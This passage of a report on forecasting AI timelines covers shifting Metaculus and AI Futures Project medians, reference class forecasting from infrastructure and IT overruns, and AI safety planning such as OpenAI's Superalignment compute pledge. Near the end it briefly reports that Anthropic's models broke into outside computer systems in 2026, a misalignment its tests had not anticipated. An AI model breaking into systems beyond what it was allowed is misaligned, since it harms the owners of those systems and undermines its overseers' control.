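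The calculation takes the early part of the distribution at face value, which may be wrong. Some forecasters may have thought that an existing system already met the criteria, and others may have entered dates years ago and never returned. Neither group would necessarily change its entries after another year without a resolution. If the whole lowest quarter consisted of such entries, the passage of time would move the median only to late 2027. The actual median lies between the two results, so we cannot tell from the published figures whether the news over those 11 months made forecasters expect AI earlier or later.

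The roughly 126 people who joined over the period could also have contributed. Even if Metaculus counted everyone equally and all 126 expected very late dates, they would have moved the median by only about six months. The reasons recorded on the site do little to explain the change. Of the user-suggested "key factors" that Metaculus displayed in October 2025, the two with the most votes were a Chinese war over Taiwan and an AI becoming a student at an art school in Vienna, while delays in connecting data centres to the electricity grid had no votes.

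The question's title has also changed. An older copy of the Metaculus page is titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, without "weakly", so readers who compare an old chart with a new one may think the forecasts concern a stronger system than they do. Metaculus has a separate question on the first "general" AI system. Its median moved only two months, from July 2032 in February 2025 to September 2032 in the copy that Longterm Wiki stored in March 2026.

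### The AI Futures Project's changing medians

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project have published reasons for their dates, so their record is more informative than an anonymous crowd's. But their dates refer to several milestones. By AGI they mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is, roughly, an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

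| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | later than Kokotajlo's |
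| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The AGI dates come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which also explains many of the changes. In July 2025 Lifland moved his date later after correcting errors in the project's model and after METR found that AI tools had slowed experienced developers down. In November he moved it again because of early results from the project's new model. Kokotajlo wrote that month that progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which presented the new model, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, largely because the project now assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Much of the move to later dates in 2025 therefore came from changes in how the forecasters modelled AI progress, not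 only from new observations of it.

Newspapers made the shift look larger than it was. Several compared a new median with 2027, which *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) had given only as the most likely year. That comparison would have shown a delay even if nobody had changed their mind. Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

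In spring 2026 both forecasters moved their automated-coder dates about a year and a half earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes this mainly to METR's time horizon measurements. METR had revised its set of tasks, new models had stayed on the faster trend, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him, so he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. At a constant doubling time of four months, that change alone moves the date about six months earlier (log₂ 3 × 4 = 6.3).

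The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, changed the dates only a little but made them conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible. The team had never settled whether its earlier forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. Ruling out slowdowns makes a date earlier even without new evidence about AI.

The same update added two new methods, one based on company revenue and one on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simple version of the second assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the uplift of an automated coder at 20 and the doubling time at five months:

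months to automated coder = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21.

Kokotajlo's estimate came to May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a shorter doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. He used the longer doubling time partly out of deference to colleagues. There was also good reason to distrust the surveys, since the developers in METR's study were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

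Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him almost the same date "independently". But he chose the inputs for all three, and the team concedes that it may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views. Its members tried not to look at results while setting inputs, although Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's output. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had set the inputs for each method without knowing one another's answers.

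The revision of November 2026 followed a report by METR. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of this below 4%. All of them now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

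A sudden large revision does not by itself violate the revision condition. A forecaster who gives some result a 4% chance, and would put a milestone at 60% after seeing it, only needs to have given the milestone at least 2.4% beforehand. Kokotajlo's median of late 2028 suggests that he gave 2027 much more than that. But a forecaster can also trust a surprising result too much. If a model makes a result so unlikely, that is some reason to doubt the result as well as the model, especially when METR's own range is so wide. Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They got the February date by keeping only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7 figure, so it depends heavily on METR being right. Naam, whose data from OpenAI and Google point to slower progress on real work, would presumably put less weight on it.

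*Quickly, There's No Time*, a blog post by thezvi, argues that people should have made many of these updates months earlier, because AI companies had already described their internal pace. Thezvi still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly below 50%. If METR mostly confirmed public information, forecasters had underreacted to it. But the companies had reasons to exaggerate, and confirmation by an outside organisation can justify a large change even when the claim is old.

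These records are too short for the excess-movement test. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only when total movement reaches at least 3. The project made about six revisions between April 2025 and November 2026. Even if each had changed the probability of AGI by 2030 by 20 percentage points, the total would be 6 × 0.2² = 0.24.

The longer history is more suggestive of bias. Lifland's median date for AGI went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031 in April 2025. If each of these five revisions had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five being earlier would be 1 in 32. At first he had deliberately leaned towards later dates, reasoning that people who work on AI safety tend to be those who expect AI early. In 2022 he wrote that he had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. This looks like a bias towards late dates that he slowly corrected.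 But if his dates had moved the other way, he might not have become a professional forecaster of fast AI progress, so there is a selection effect in whose history people read. His next two revisions, in 2025, were to later dates, which is hard to explain by a bias in one fixed direction.

### Updates that people can foresee

Carlsmith suspects that many people know roughly what AI will be able to do in a few years, and know or could work out that seeing it would change their minds, but still wait to see it before revising their views. He describes a gap between their explicit beliefs, which follow the trend, and their gut reactions, which respond only to systems they can use.

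Suppose the person in the GPT-6 example underestimates their reaction and expects to put the chance of catastrophe at only 20% after seeing a frightening model. Today's estimate is then 18% instead of 42%, and most of the later rise to 50% was foreseeable. Carlsmith found a similar mistake in his own work. In a report on AI risk, he had put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%, which implies a risk of only about 8% if such systems exist (5 / 65). When he imagined facing them, he expected to be much more worried than that, and he concluded that 5% was too low.

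The condition also means that a forecaster should never think it more than 50% likely that their probability will double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 5% chance, and would raise that to 50% after seeing an AI do a month of research unaided, must put the chance of seeing that before the deadline at 10% or less.

A predictable change in one's feelings is not always a reason to change a forecast today. Carlsmith gives the example of a person with a phobia of flying, who knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane but should not raise their estimate now. He trusts his future self on AI because he will have seen more by then, but admits that this is a judgement call. A commenter on his essay adds that repeated updates in one direction can be rational. Someone who expects AI to stall before it becomes dangerous should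 become slightly more worried each year that it does not stall, and much less worried if it does.

One could test Carlsmith's idea on dates by asking forecasters how likely several possible results are next year, such as different METR time horizons, and what probability they would give AGI by 2030 after each. The average of those probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, should equal their present probability. If it is consistently higher, they are postponing an update they can already foresee.

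### Tests that need no long record

A forecaster's answers to related questions can be inconsistent on a single day, as the AI Impacts wording experiments showed for groups of researchers. The Metaculus medians of February 2025 may also be inconsistent. Forecasters put weakly general AI in October 2027 and the first superintelligent AI 42.2 months after it, which adds up to April 2031. They put the first general AI in July 2032, fifteen months later. A superintelligent system should count as a general one, unless the criteria for general AI require something it might lack, such as physical dexterity.

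Adding medians exaggerates this inconsistency, because when both waits have a long tail of late possibilities, the median of the total is usually later than the sum of the medians. Different people may also have answered the three questions. A better test would be to ask the same people for the probability of each milestone by 2031. If any superintelligence would also count as general AI, anyone who gives superintelligence a higher probability than general AI has made a mistake.

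Some survey answers that seem related need not agree. Epoch AI notes that a person can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect HLMI to arrive late, because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it. That combination of answers would therefore show a disagreement about benchmarks, not a bias.

Comparing groups with different incentives is another way to look for bias before the outcome is known. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives this about a 6% chance, under its own more precise definition. A company has more to gain from an early date than an outside researcher does, because an early date attracts investors and recruits. But company staff see unreleased models, so an honest insider could expect powerful AI sooner. AI Futures Project reports that some company researchers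 give early dates in private as well as in public, which suggests that publicity isn't the whole explanation. Enthusiasm or self-selection could still contribute. A company could better distinguish these motives by asking a random half of its researchers to forecast anonymously, with a reward for accuracy, and the other half to forecast under their own names.

None of these checks can measure how much of the error in a group's forecasts is bias and how much is noise. Satopää and colleagues' model can, but it needs probability forecasts of many events that have resolved, preferably from two groups that faced the same questions. It estimates bias from how far forecasts lie above or below the actual frequency of events, information from how closely they track which events happened, and noise from the remaining variation. The geopolitical tournaments supplied hundreds of such events. Far fewer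 of the events that AI forecasters predicted have resolved, and many of those depended on the same advances in language models. However many people forecast a date for AGI, the model can't use their forecasts until AGI arrives or the dates pass.

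## What completed projects show when there are few comparable cases

Once a road, railway or computer system is finished, researchers can compare its planned cost and duration with the actual figures. These comparisons are the main evidence outside the laboratory that people underestimate both when planning their work. They are hard to apply to advanced AI because nobody has completed a project much like it.

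### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting corrects an estimate by using the outcomes of similar projects. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes three steps. The planner first chooses a class of completed projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable. The planner then collects the distribution of their outcomes, such as how far each one went over budget, and finally uses it to adjust the new estimate. The planner does not have to predict what will go wrong. Flyvbjerg calls this an "outside view", in contrast to an "inside view" that works from the details of the plan.

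The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once belonged to a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team estimated that it would need 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years. The expert had already known this when giving an estimate in the same range as everyone else's. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

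The first recorded use of the method on a real project was in 2004, for a proposed second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters put the base cost at £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), the reference class contained 46 rail projects. Half of the projects in such a class stay within 40% of their estimates, which gives the first row of the table.

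| Accepted risk of going over budget | Uplift | Budget for the tram |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | £357 million |
| 20% | 57% | £400 million |
| 10% | 68% | £428 million |

The promoters' budget therefore had less than an even chance of being enough. The engineers who reviewed it thought even the higher figures might be too low, because the tram was at an earlier stage of planning than the projects in the class had been.

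*The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* lists the UK, the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland among the places that have used reference class forecasting, but their use of it does not show that it works. Flyvbjerg's evidence that it improves accuracy came from psychology experiments and stories like Kahneman's, not from finished railways that planners had budgeted with it.

### Overruns and their long tail

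Flyvbjerg found average inflation-adjusted cost overruns of 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. Cost estimates had not become more accurate in 70 years.

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compares estimated and actual costs for 4,677 IT projects. The median project cost what planners had estimated, and overruns were about as common as underruns. But the average project cost 1.8 times its estimate, because some went far over. The worst was a software job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

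Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the overruns roughly follow a power law. The exponent that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted implies

share of these projects with a cost ratio above x = (x / 2)^−1.3.

This tail contained 495 projects, about a tenth of the total. On the fitted curve, about 41% of them would cost more than four times their estimate, and 12% more than ten times. Their average cost on that curve was 8.7 times the estimate, which is enough to explain the whole gap between the median cost ratio of 1.0 and the mean of 1.8 across all projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the tail comes from links between components, since a fault in one part can force changes to many others.

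Flyvbjerg advised funders of many transport projects to apply the 50% uplift, which adds the median overrun to the budget, because savings on one project can pay for overruns on another. That is roughly right for rail, where the median overrun (40%) is close to the mean (45%). For IT projects, where the median overrun is zero, the same rule would add nothing to the budget, and a funder with many projects of equal size would go 80% over budget.

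The true record for IT is probably worse. The data leave out cancelled projects, and only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached agreed to take part. The estimates also typically included a contingency of up to 15%, so a median ratio of 1.0 doesn't mean planners' underlying estimates were right.

### Optimism, understatement or selection

Flyvbjerg argues that honest technical error cannot explain the transport overruns. Errors caused by poor data would average close to zero and shrink as methods improved, but the planners' errors have done neither. He attributes the overruns to optimism bias and to strategic misrepresentation, which means deliberately lowering an estimate to win approval. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) proposes that psychological biases such as optimism dominate in small projects that senior managers ignore, and that political biases dominate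 in large projects that matter to them.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that overruns can arise even when forecasters are neither optimistic nor dishonest. Suppose two rival projects would each cost £100 million, and each is independently estimated at £80 million or £120 million with equal probability. The estimates are right on average, but the government builds the project with the lower one. In three cases out of four, at least one estimate is £80 million, so the chosen project's estimate averages £90 million. The government therefore pays, on average, £10 million more than it expected.

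This selection effect weakens both of Flyvbjerg's arguments against honest error. Errors in the winning estimates do not average zero, and overruns persist as long as estimates are noisy and governments prefer low ones. Eliasson and Fosgerau's examples from a database of projects indicated that the effect "may be substantial", but it is still unclear how much of a 45% overrun it explains. It cannot explain every underestimate of work, since the psychology students who finished their theses late had not been selected for their low estimates.

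An uplift based on completed projects can work whatever caused their overruns, provided the new project went through the same kind of selection and its planners face the same pressures. A research programme inside an AI laboratory may have had no rival bids. If selection causes most transport overruns, a transport uplift would be too large for such a programme. Planners who deliberately understate their estimates may resist the method or cut their first estimate further, so Flyvbjerg recommends independent reviews and penalties for misleading forecasts.

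### First-of-a-kind projects

AI developers are attempting things that nobody has done before, so it matters whether novelty makes underestimation worse. Merrow, Phillips and Myers examined this for RAND in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (1981), using 44 North American chemical plants, most of which used some technology new to commercial production. They had 106 cost estimates for 40 of the plants, made at successive stages of planning. They removed the effects of inflation, changes in what the plant was meant to produce, new regulations, strikes and bad weather, which together explained only about a quarter of the underestimation.

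| Stage of the estimate | Average estimate, as a share of actual cost | Range that engineers conventionally expected |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest, during research and development | 49% | 60–140% |
| Second | 62% | 70–130% |
| Third | 78% | 80–120% |
| Fourth | 83% | 90–110% |
| Latest, after detailed engineering | 93% | 95–105% |

At every stage, the average estimate was below the range that engineers thought reasonable. The first row is the least certain because it is based on only seven estimates.

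Merrow and colleagues then fitted an equation for the accuracy of an estimate:

estimate / actual cost = 1.122 − 0.0030 N − 0.021 I − 0.011 C + 0.0011 D − b P.

N is the percentage of the investment in commercially unproven technology. I is a score from 0 to 5 for problems with impurities during development, C is the number of process steps, and D is a percentage score for how much the estimate covers. P runs from 2 for a fully defined project to 8 for an undefined one. The coefficient b is 0.040 for a process that developers have demonstrated on a large scale and 0.064 for one still in research and development.

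For an early estimate with P = 6 and average values of I, C and D, the equation gives a ratio of 0.81 if all the technology is proven, so the plant would cost 1.24 times the estimate. If half of the investment goes into unproven technology and the process is still in development, the ratio is 0.52 and the plant would cost 1.93 times the estimate, an overrun nearly four times as large.

RAND's explanation doesn't depend on wishful thinking, because even a careful estimator with no stake in the project cannot include the cost of a clean-up step if nobody yet knows that the plant will need one. As engineers learn more, they often have to add equipment or use more expensive materials, so omissions tend to make the estimate too low.

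The equation explains 83% of the variation, but only among the plants Merrow and colleagues used to derive it, and after they had tried many other variables. Companies also helped choose the plants, although RAND asked them not to pick any solely because it had gone badly. Production disappointed as well as cost, with more than half of the plants missing their production goals in the second six months after start-up. Anyone who counts a project as finished when it opens will miss such failures.

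The UK government's rules include an allowance for novelty. In its *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*, HM Treasury tells planners who lack better data to start with the following additions, which come from the consultancy Mott MacDonald's 2002 study of past projects.

| Type of project | Added to cost | Added to duration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 4% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 39% |
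| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 25% |
| Equipment and development, including software | 200% | 54% |

These figures are averages of past overruns at an early planning stage, although the Treasury calls them "upper bounds", and individual projects can overrun by much more. Planners may reduce the figures as they deal with particular risks. In the Treasury's example, the budget for a specialist hospital rises from £100 million to £151 million, then falls to £139 million after the planners take steps such as finding an experienced contractor and checking the site. The Treasury calls the whole overrun "optimism bias", whatever caused it.

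These additions are weaker evidence about novelty than they seem, because a project can count as non-standard for being very complex or difficult as well as for being innovative or mostly unique. The Treasury attributes 14% of the cost overrun on non-standard buildings to innovation and technology, which is about 7 of the 51 percentage points. For standard buildings the figure is about 1 of the 24. On this breakdown, novelty directly explains only about 6 of the 27 points between the two types. The largest cause for both is an inadequate business case, though planners may write a poor one partly because nobody has built anything similar.

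The Treasury's 200% figure for equipment and development is also far from what Flyvbjerg and colleagues later found for IT projects, which was an average overrun of 80% and a median of zero. The Treasury's category is broader, its data are older, and it has no published distribution that a planner could use to choose a level of risk.

### No cases, few cases and many

The plants RAND studied are good evidence that new technology can increase underestimation. But a planner with no comparable completed project cannot measure the bias, which could be small. A team's estimate for a completely new kind of project may well be sound, even if no one can confirm it.

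Statisticians deal with thin evidence by giving it less weight, a technique called shrinkage. If a class contains n completed projects, its average overrun gets the weight n / (n + k), and the rest of the weight goes to a fallback value:

correction = [n / (n + k)] × average overrun in the class + [k / (n + k)] × fallback.

The constant k is the variance among projects within a class divided by the variance among the true averages of different classes. Flyvbjerg's rail overruns have a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, and his average overruns for rail, roads and bridges have a standard deviation of about 12, so k is very roughly (38 / 12)² ≈ 10.

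Suppose a team expects its project to take 24 months, and similar projects took twice as long as planned on average. The table uses k = 10 and two fallback values for the overrun. The first is zero, which leaves the team's own estimate in place, and the second is 50%, taken from a broader class of projects.

| Comparable projects (n) | Weight, n / (n + 10) | Forecast with a fallback of 0% | Forecast with a fallback of 50% |
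|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 months | 36 months |
| 3 | 0.23 | 29.5 months | 38.8 months |
| 30 | 0.75 | 42 months | 45 months |

The choice of fallback changes the forecast by only three months when there are 30 cases, but by a year when there are none, and the formula doesn't determine which fallback to use. The 24 months in the first row is the team's original estimate, so it isn't evidence that the team was right. The value of k is also unreliable for an unfamiliar kind of project, because estimating it takes data too.

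Three cases can mislead a planner when a few projects overrun by far more than the rest. If one IT project in ten more than doubles in cost, there is about a 73% chance that three randomly chosen projects will include none of these. The planner would then see no extreme overruns and apply a small correction. With 30 projects, the chance of including none falls to about 4%.

Planners sometimes know that a bias exists but still cannot correct for it in a single project. In RAND's data, the earliest estimates averaged 49% of actual cost, with a range of about 27% to 72% within one standard deviation. The right multiplier for a new plant could easily have been anything from 1.4 to 3.7. Planners can also borrow a correction from a broader class of projects without having measured the bias in their own kind of project, as in the right-hand column of the table. How well that correction works depends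 on how comparable the projects are.

### Choosing a class for advanced AI

Engineers disagree about which reference class to use even for familiar projects. *Construction contingencies in infrastructure*, on the surveyors' website isurv, describes a debate over HS2, a British high-speed railway. Some people on the project argued that it is not a railway until the later stages, when builders install the railway systems. The rail uplift, or addition to the cost estimate, for an even chance of staying within budget is 40%, while the Treasury's starting figure for non-standard civil engineering is 66%.

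For an AI project the range is far wider. The table applies the records of four possible reference classes to a laboratory's hypothetical plan to build a new AI system in 24 months. The software figure comes from a study, cited by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, of 106 projects at one company. The last row uses Todd's rule of thumb that what AI company leaders promise within six months takes six to 18 months.

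| Class | Past record | Adjusted forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and development projects | 54% longer than planned | 37 months |
| Software projects at one company | Twice as long as planned | 48 months |
| Curriculum projects recalled by Kahneman's colleague | 7 to 10 years; 40% never finished | 84 to 120 months, if ever |
| Promises by AI company leaders | One to three times as long | 24 to 72 months |

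Software projects are numerous and involve much of the same daily work as AI development, but their teams usually know that the product is possible. Research programmes are closer to the task if the laboratory still has a scientific problem to solve. However, failed programmes often leave no record, and this report can use the curriculum projects in their place only because Kahneman's colleague happened to remember the failures. Earlier AI models use the most similar methods, but there are few of them, and a handful of companies built them. Those companies rarely publish their original schedules, so forecasters who use this class have to rely on public promises, which may be targets rather than forecasts.

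No statistical test can show which of these classes is right before the project ends, so the choice depends on what the forecaster expects to cause the delay. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is coordinating hundreds of engineers will choose software, while someone who thinks it is a missing idea will choose research. Reference class forecasting is supposed to make such judgements about the project's details unnecessary, but choosing the class requires them. An honest forecaster would give the results for several classes and state the assumption behind each.

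### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Past technologies can also help estimate how likely anyone is to develop AGI by a given year. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson tried to estimate this using as little information about current AI as possible. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that the framework treats AI development as a series of trials, each with some chance of producing AGI. The forecaster chooses the chance of success on the first trial, using other ambitious technological goals as a guide, and lowers it as trials fail.

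In a simple version, each year is one trial and the chance of success in the first year is 1 in N. If the starting guess carries as much weight as one observed success (Davidson's report calls this a "virtual success"), then after n failed years

chance of success in the next year = 1 / (N + n)

chance of success within the next m years = m / (N + n + m − 1).

If the trials began in 1956, the year of the workshop that gave AI its name, there had been 64 failures by 2020. The chance of AGI in the following 16 years is 8.9% for N = 100, 4.2% for N = 300 and 1.5% for N = 1,000. The class of past technologies sets N, so the choice of class changes the estimate about sixfold across this range.

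The estimate also depends on how a trial is defined. If each calendar year is a trial, the next 16 years add a quarter as many trials as the past 64. But if a trial is a fixed amount of research, and annual research doubles every eight years, the next 16 years add about three times as many trials as all the years before. Davidson also considered trials measured in researcher-years and in the compute used to develop AI. His central estimate was about 8% by 2036, and other reasonable choices gave 1% to 18%. For 2100, his central estimate was 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%.

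These probabilities are much lower than those of most current forecasters, but that does not make them wrong, because a prior is only a starting point. Davidson left out nearly everything known about how fast AI is improving, so a forecaster who starts at 8% and then accounts for recent progress could end up far higher.

Commenters disagreed over whether the starting point is meaningful. One commenter on a forum copy of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that AI research has no clear "first trial", so a probability for it is useless. This is a serious problem for N, which nobody can observe. A defender can reply that everyone who gives a date for AGI implicitly assumes some rate of success, and that Davidson states his explicitly.

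Another commenter, on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, pointed out that the same prior should apply to other technologies in the same classes, such as mind reading or medicine that extends life faster than people age. Historians could test the prior by listing ambitious goals that researchers had announced by, say, 1950, and counting how many had been reached after each decade. The list would have to come from documents of the time, because people today remember the successes better.

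A third comment, under the same post, uses a very different reference class. It treats a person who wonders about AI dates as a random member of the group of everyone who will ever wonder about them before AGI arrives. If the number of such people grows exponentially, about half of them live during the last doubling before AGI, so AGI is probably close. This is also an outside view, and it gives a much earlier date than Davidson's, but it relies on the doubtful assumption that one's own place in the group is random.

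### The dispute over the outside view

Flyvbjerg thinks an outside view is much more likely to be realistic than an inside view applied with equal skill. He concedes that the method may miss outcomes beyond all precedent and that choosing a reference class is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies, both of which matter for AI. He argues for using it on unusual projects because most of them are new only to the people planning them. A city's first metro line, for example, is new to the city, but engineers have built many others. That argument does not apply to an AI that can do all human work, because nobody has built one.

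The underlying disagreement is about whether the causes of past delays will also operate in the new case. Kahneman's expert could not think of any relevant way in which the present team was better than earlier ones, so the class was a good guide. Someone who rejects a class for AI should be able to name the difference and say how it changes the expected delay, because most of the teams in RAND's data would also have found it plausible that their project was different.

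Parts of an AI project may have good reference classes even if the whole does not. Companies have built many data centres and power plants, and the overruns on those projects are a sensible guide to the next one. A forecaster can use an outside view for those parts and give a wide range for the research.

### Project overruns and industry-wide trends

The tendency of individual projects to overrun does not necessarily mean that forecasts of AI progress are too early, because these forecasts usually ask when anyone will reach a milestone, not when a particular team will. If five laboratories each have a 30% chance of finishing on time, about the share of students who did so in the thesis experiment, and their delays are independent, the chance that at least one finishes on time is 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%. The milestone would probably arrive on schedule even though most of the teams would be late. A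 shared problem, such as a shortage of chips, would bring the chance back towards 30%.

Past trends also include the effect of past delays. METR's time horizon doubled every seven months even though the teams involved presumably often ran late, so someone who extends that trend and then adds 54% for delays would count the same delays twice. Merrow and colleagues warned of a similar error in 1981. Some firms had already begun adding RAND's expected cost growth to their estimates, and a reviewer who didn't know this might add it again. This argument holds only if delays stay about as bad as they were. If data centres start to wait much longer for electricity than before, extending the old trend will give dates that are too early.

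A railway that costs 45% more than planned is usually still the same railway, but AI developers who spend more than forecasters expected can train larger models and run more experiments. When forecasters underestimate spending, progress may therefore also be faster than they expected.

Project estimates and AI timeline forecasts have also been revised in opposite directions. In RAND's data, cost estimates rose towards the true figure as work advanced. If AI dates behaved like project schedules, they would keep slipping later. Sarma and colleagues report that the dates instead moved earlier over about five years in surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models. They add that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check any of these methods against, so the shift shows only that forecasters changed their minds.

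Overruns become a better guide when a milestone depends on a single project, such as safety research that one laboratory has to complete before a release. The last steps towards advanced AI could also depend on a single project, or nearly so, if they cost so much that only one or two companies can attempt them. The advantage of many attempts would then mostly disappear, and one company's delay would delay the whole industry.

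## Plans and budgets for AI safety work

Measuring overruns in AI safety work would require records of many finished projects, with each project's original estimate, its actual cost and duration, and what the team delivered. Anthropic publishes something close to this, but only for seven goals over eight months. Most of the other evidence comes from one research programme that ended early and a few pauses in training. These cases can show how a safety plan goes wrong, but they are too few and too different to give an average overrun.

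Safety work can fall short of a plan without any forecasting error. Planners may underestimate the work, but they may also decide later that something else matters more, or promise resources without working out the cost. The remedy depends on the cause, so a larger allowance for overruns does not help a team whose managers refuse to give it the chips in its budget.

### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

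In July 2023 OpenAI founded its Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years.

Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the team, which by then had about 25 people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%. His half-dozen anonymous sources said that the team drew on a compute budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and that managers routinely refused the team's requests for more chips between budget meetings. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. A 2026 New Yorker investigation, as summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share at around 1–2% and said it was on the oldest hardware.

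The size of the shortfall depends on what the 20% meant. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate it, and gave three possible readings. In the table, 100 units is the amount of computation that the chips OpenAI had in July 2023 could do in a year.

| Reading of the pledge | Units in the first year | Units over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20 | 80 |
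| 5% each year | 5 | 20 |
| 1–2% for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1 to 2 | 20 |

If the team received 1–2% of the July 2023 amount, it got at most a tenth of what it was due under the 20% reading, but everything it was due so far under the last reading. If the 1–2% was instead a share of OpenAI's total compute at the time, which was presumably growing, the team received somewhat more than 1–2% of the July 2023 amount. OpenAI had also written that it expected many teams to contribute, so compute that other teams used on the problem might count towards the pledge.

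The pledge was smaller than it sounded under any of these readings, because it was based on the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's capacity tripled every year, it would have 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units in the four years, or 4,000 in total. The promised 20 to 80 units would be 0.5–2% of that total.

This seems to have happened mainly because nobody had worked out what the promise would require. The announcement doesn't estimate how many chips the team would need for the experiments it wanted to run. Priorities seem to have mattered too. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Five of Kahn's sources said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost his influence in the company. Another said the shortage had existed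 from the start, which would fit a lack of planning better than a change of priorities. None of this suggests that the researchers had underestimated how much compute they needed.

### How long alignment was supposed to take

In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike said the goal was to solve the alignment of superintelligence (getting AI that is far more capable than people to do what people intend) by mid-2027. This four-year deadline was a target rather than a forecast, since Leike called the goal ambitious and OpenAI wrote that success was not guaranteed.

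The target also depended on the 20% of compute and on AI assistance. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level and have it do much of the remaining work. If nobody has solved the problem by mid-2027, that will be poor evidence of the planning fallacy, since the team had less than a year and a fraction of the resources.

When he left, Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that its research was getting harder to do. He was complaining about resources and did not give a new estimate of how long the work would take. More recent statements from the laboratories come from other people and concern today's models, but they don't seem to describe a problem that is months from a solution. After its models broke into outside computer systems in 2026, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release tests had not led it to expect misalignment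 this severe, and called the field "unsettled science".

A more useful estimate would give a range of completion dates for each level of resources, such as 5% or 20% of a company's compute. Reviewers could then tell whether a missed date was due to a bad forecast or to the company not providing the planned resources.

### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap in February 2026 as part of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the roadmap as a list of non-binding goals. The table compares the original target dates with the results in Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of goals that the company has completed, changed or dropped.

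| Goal | Original target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Done by 2 April |
| Report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Done on 29 March |
| List what extreme security would require and cost | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September and broadly done by then |
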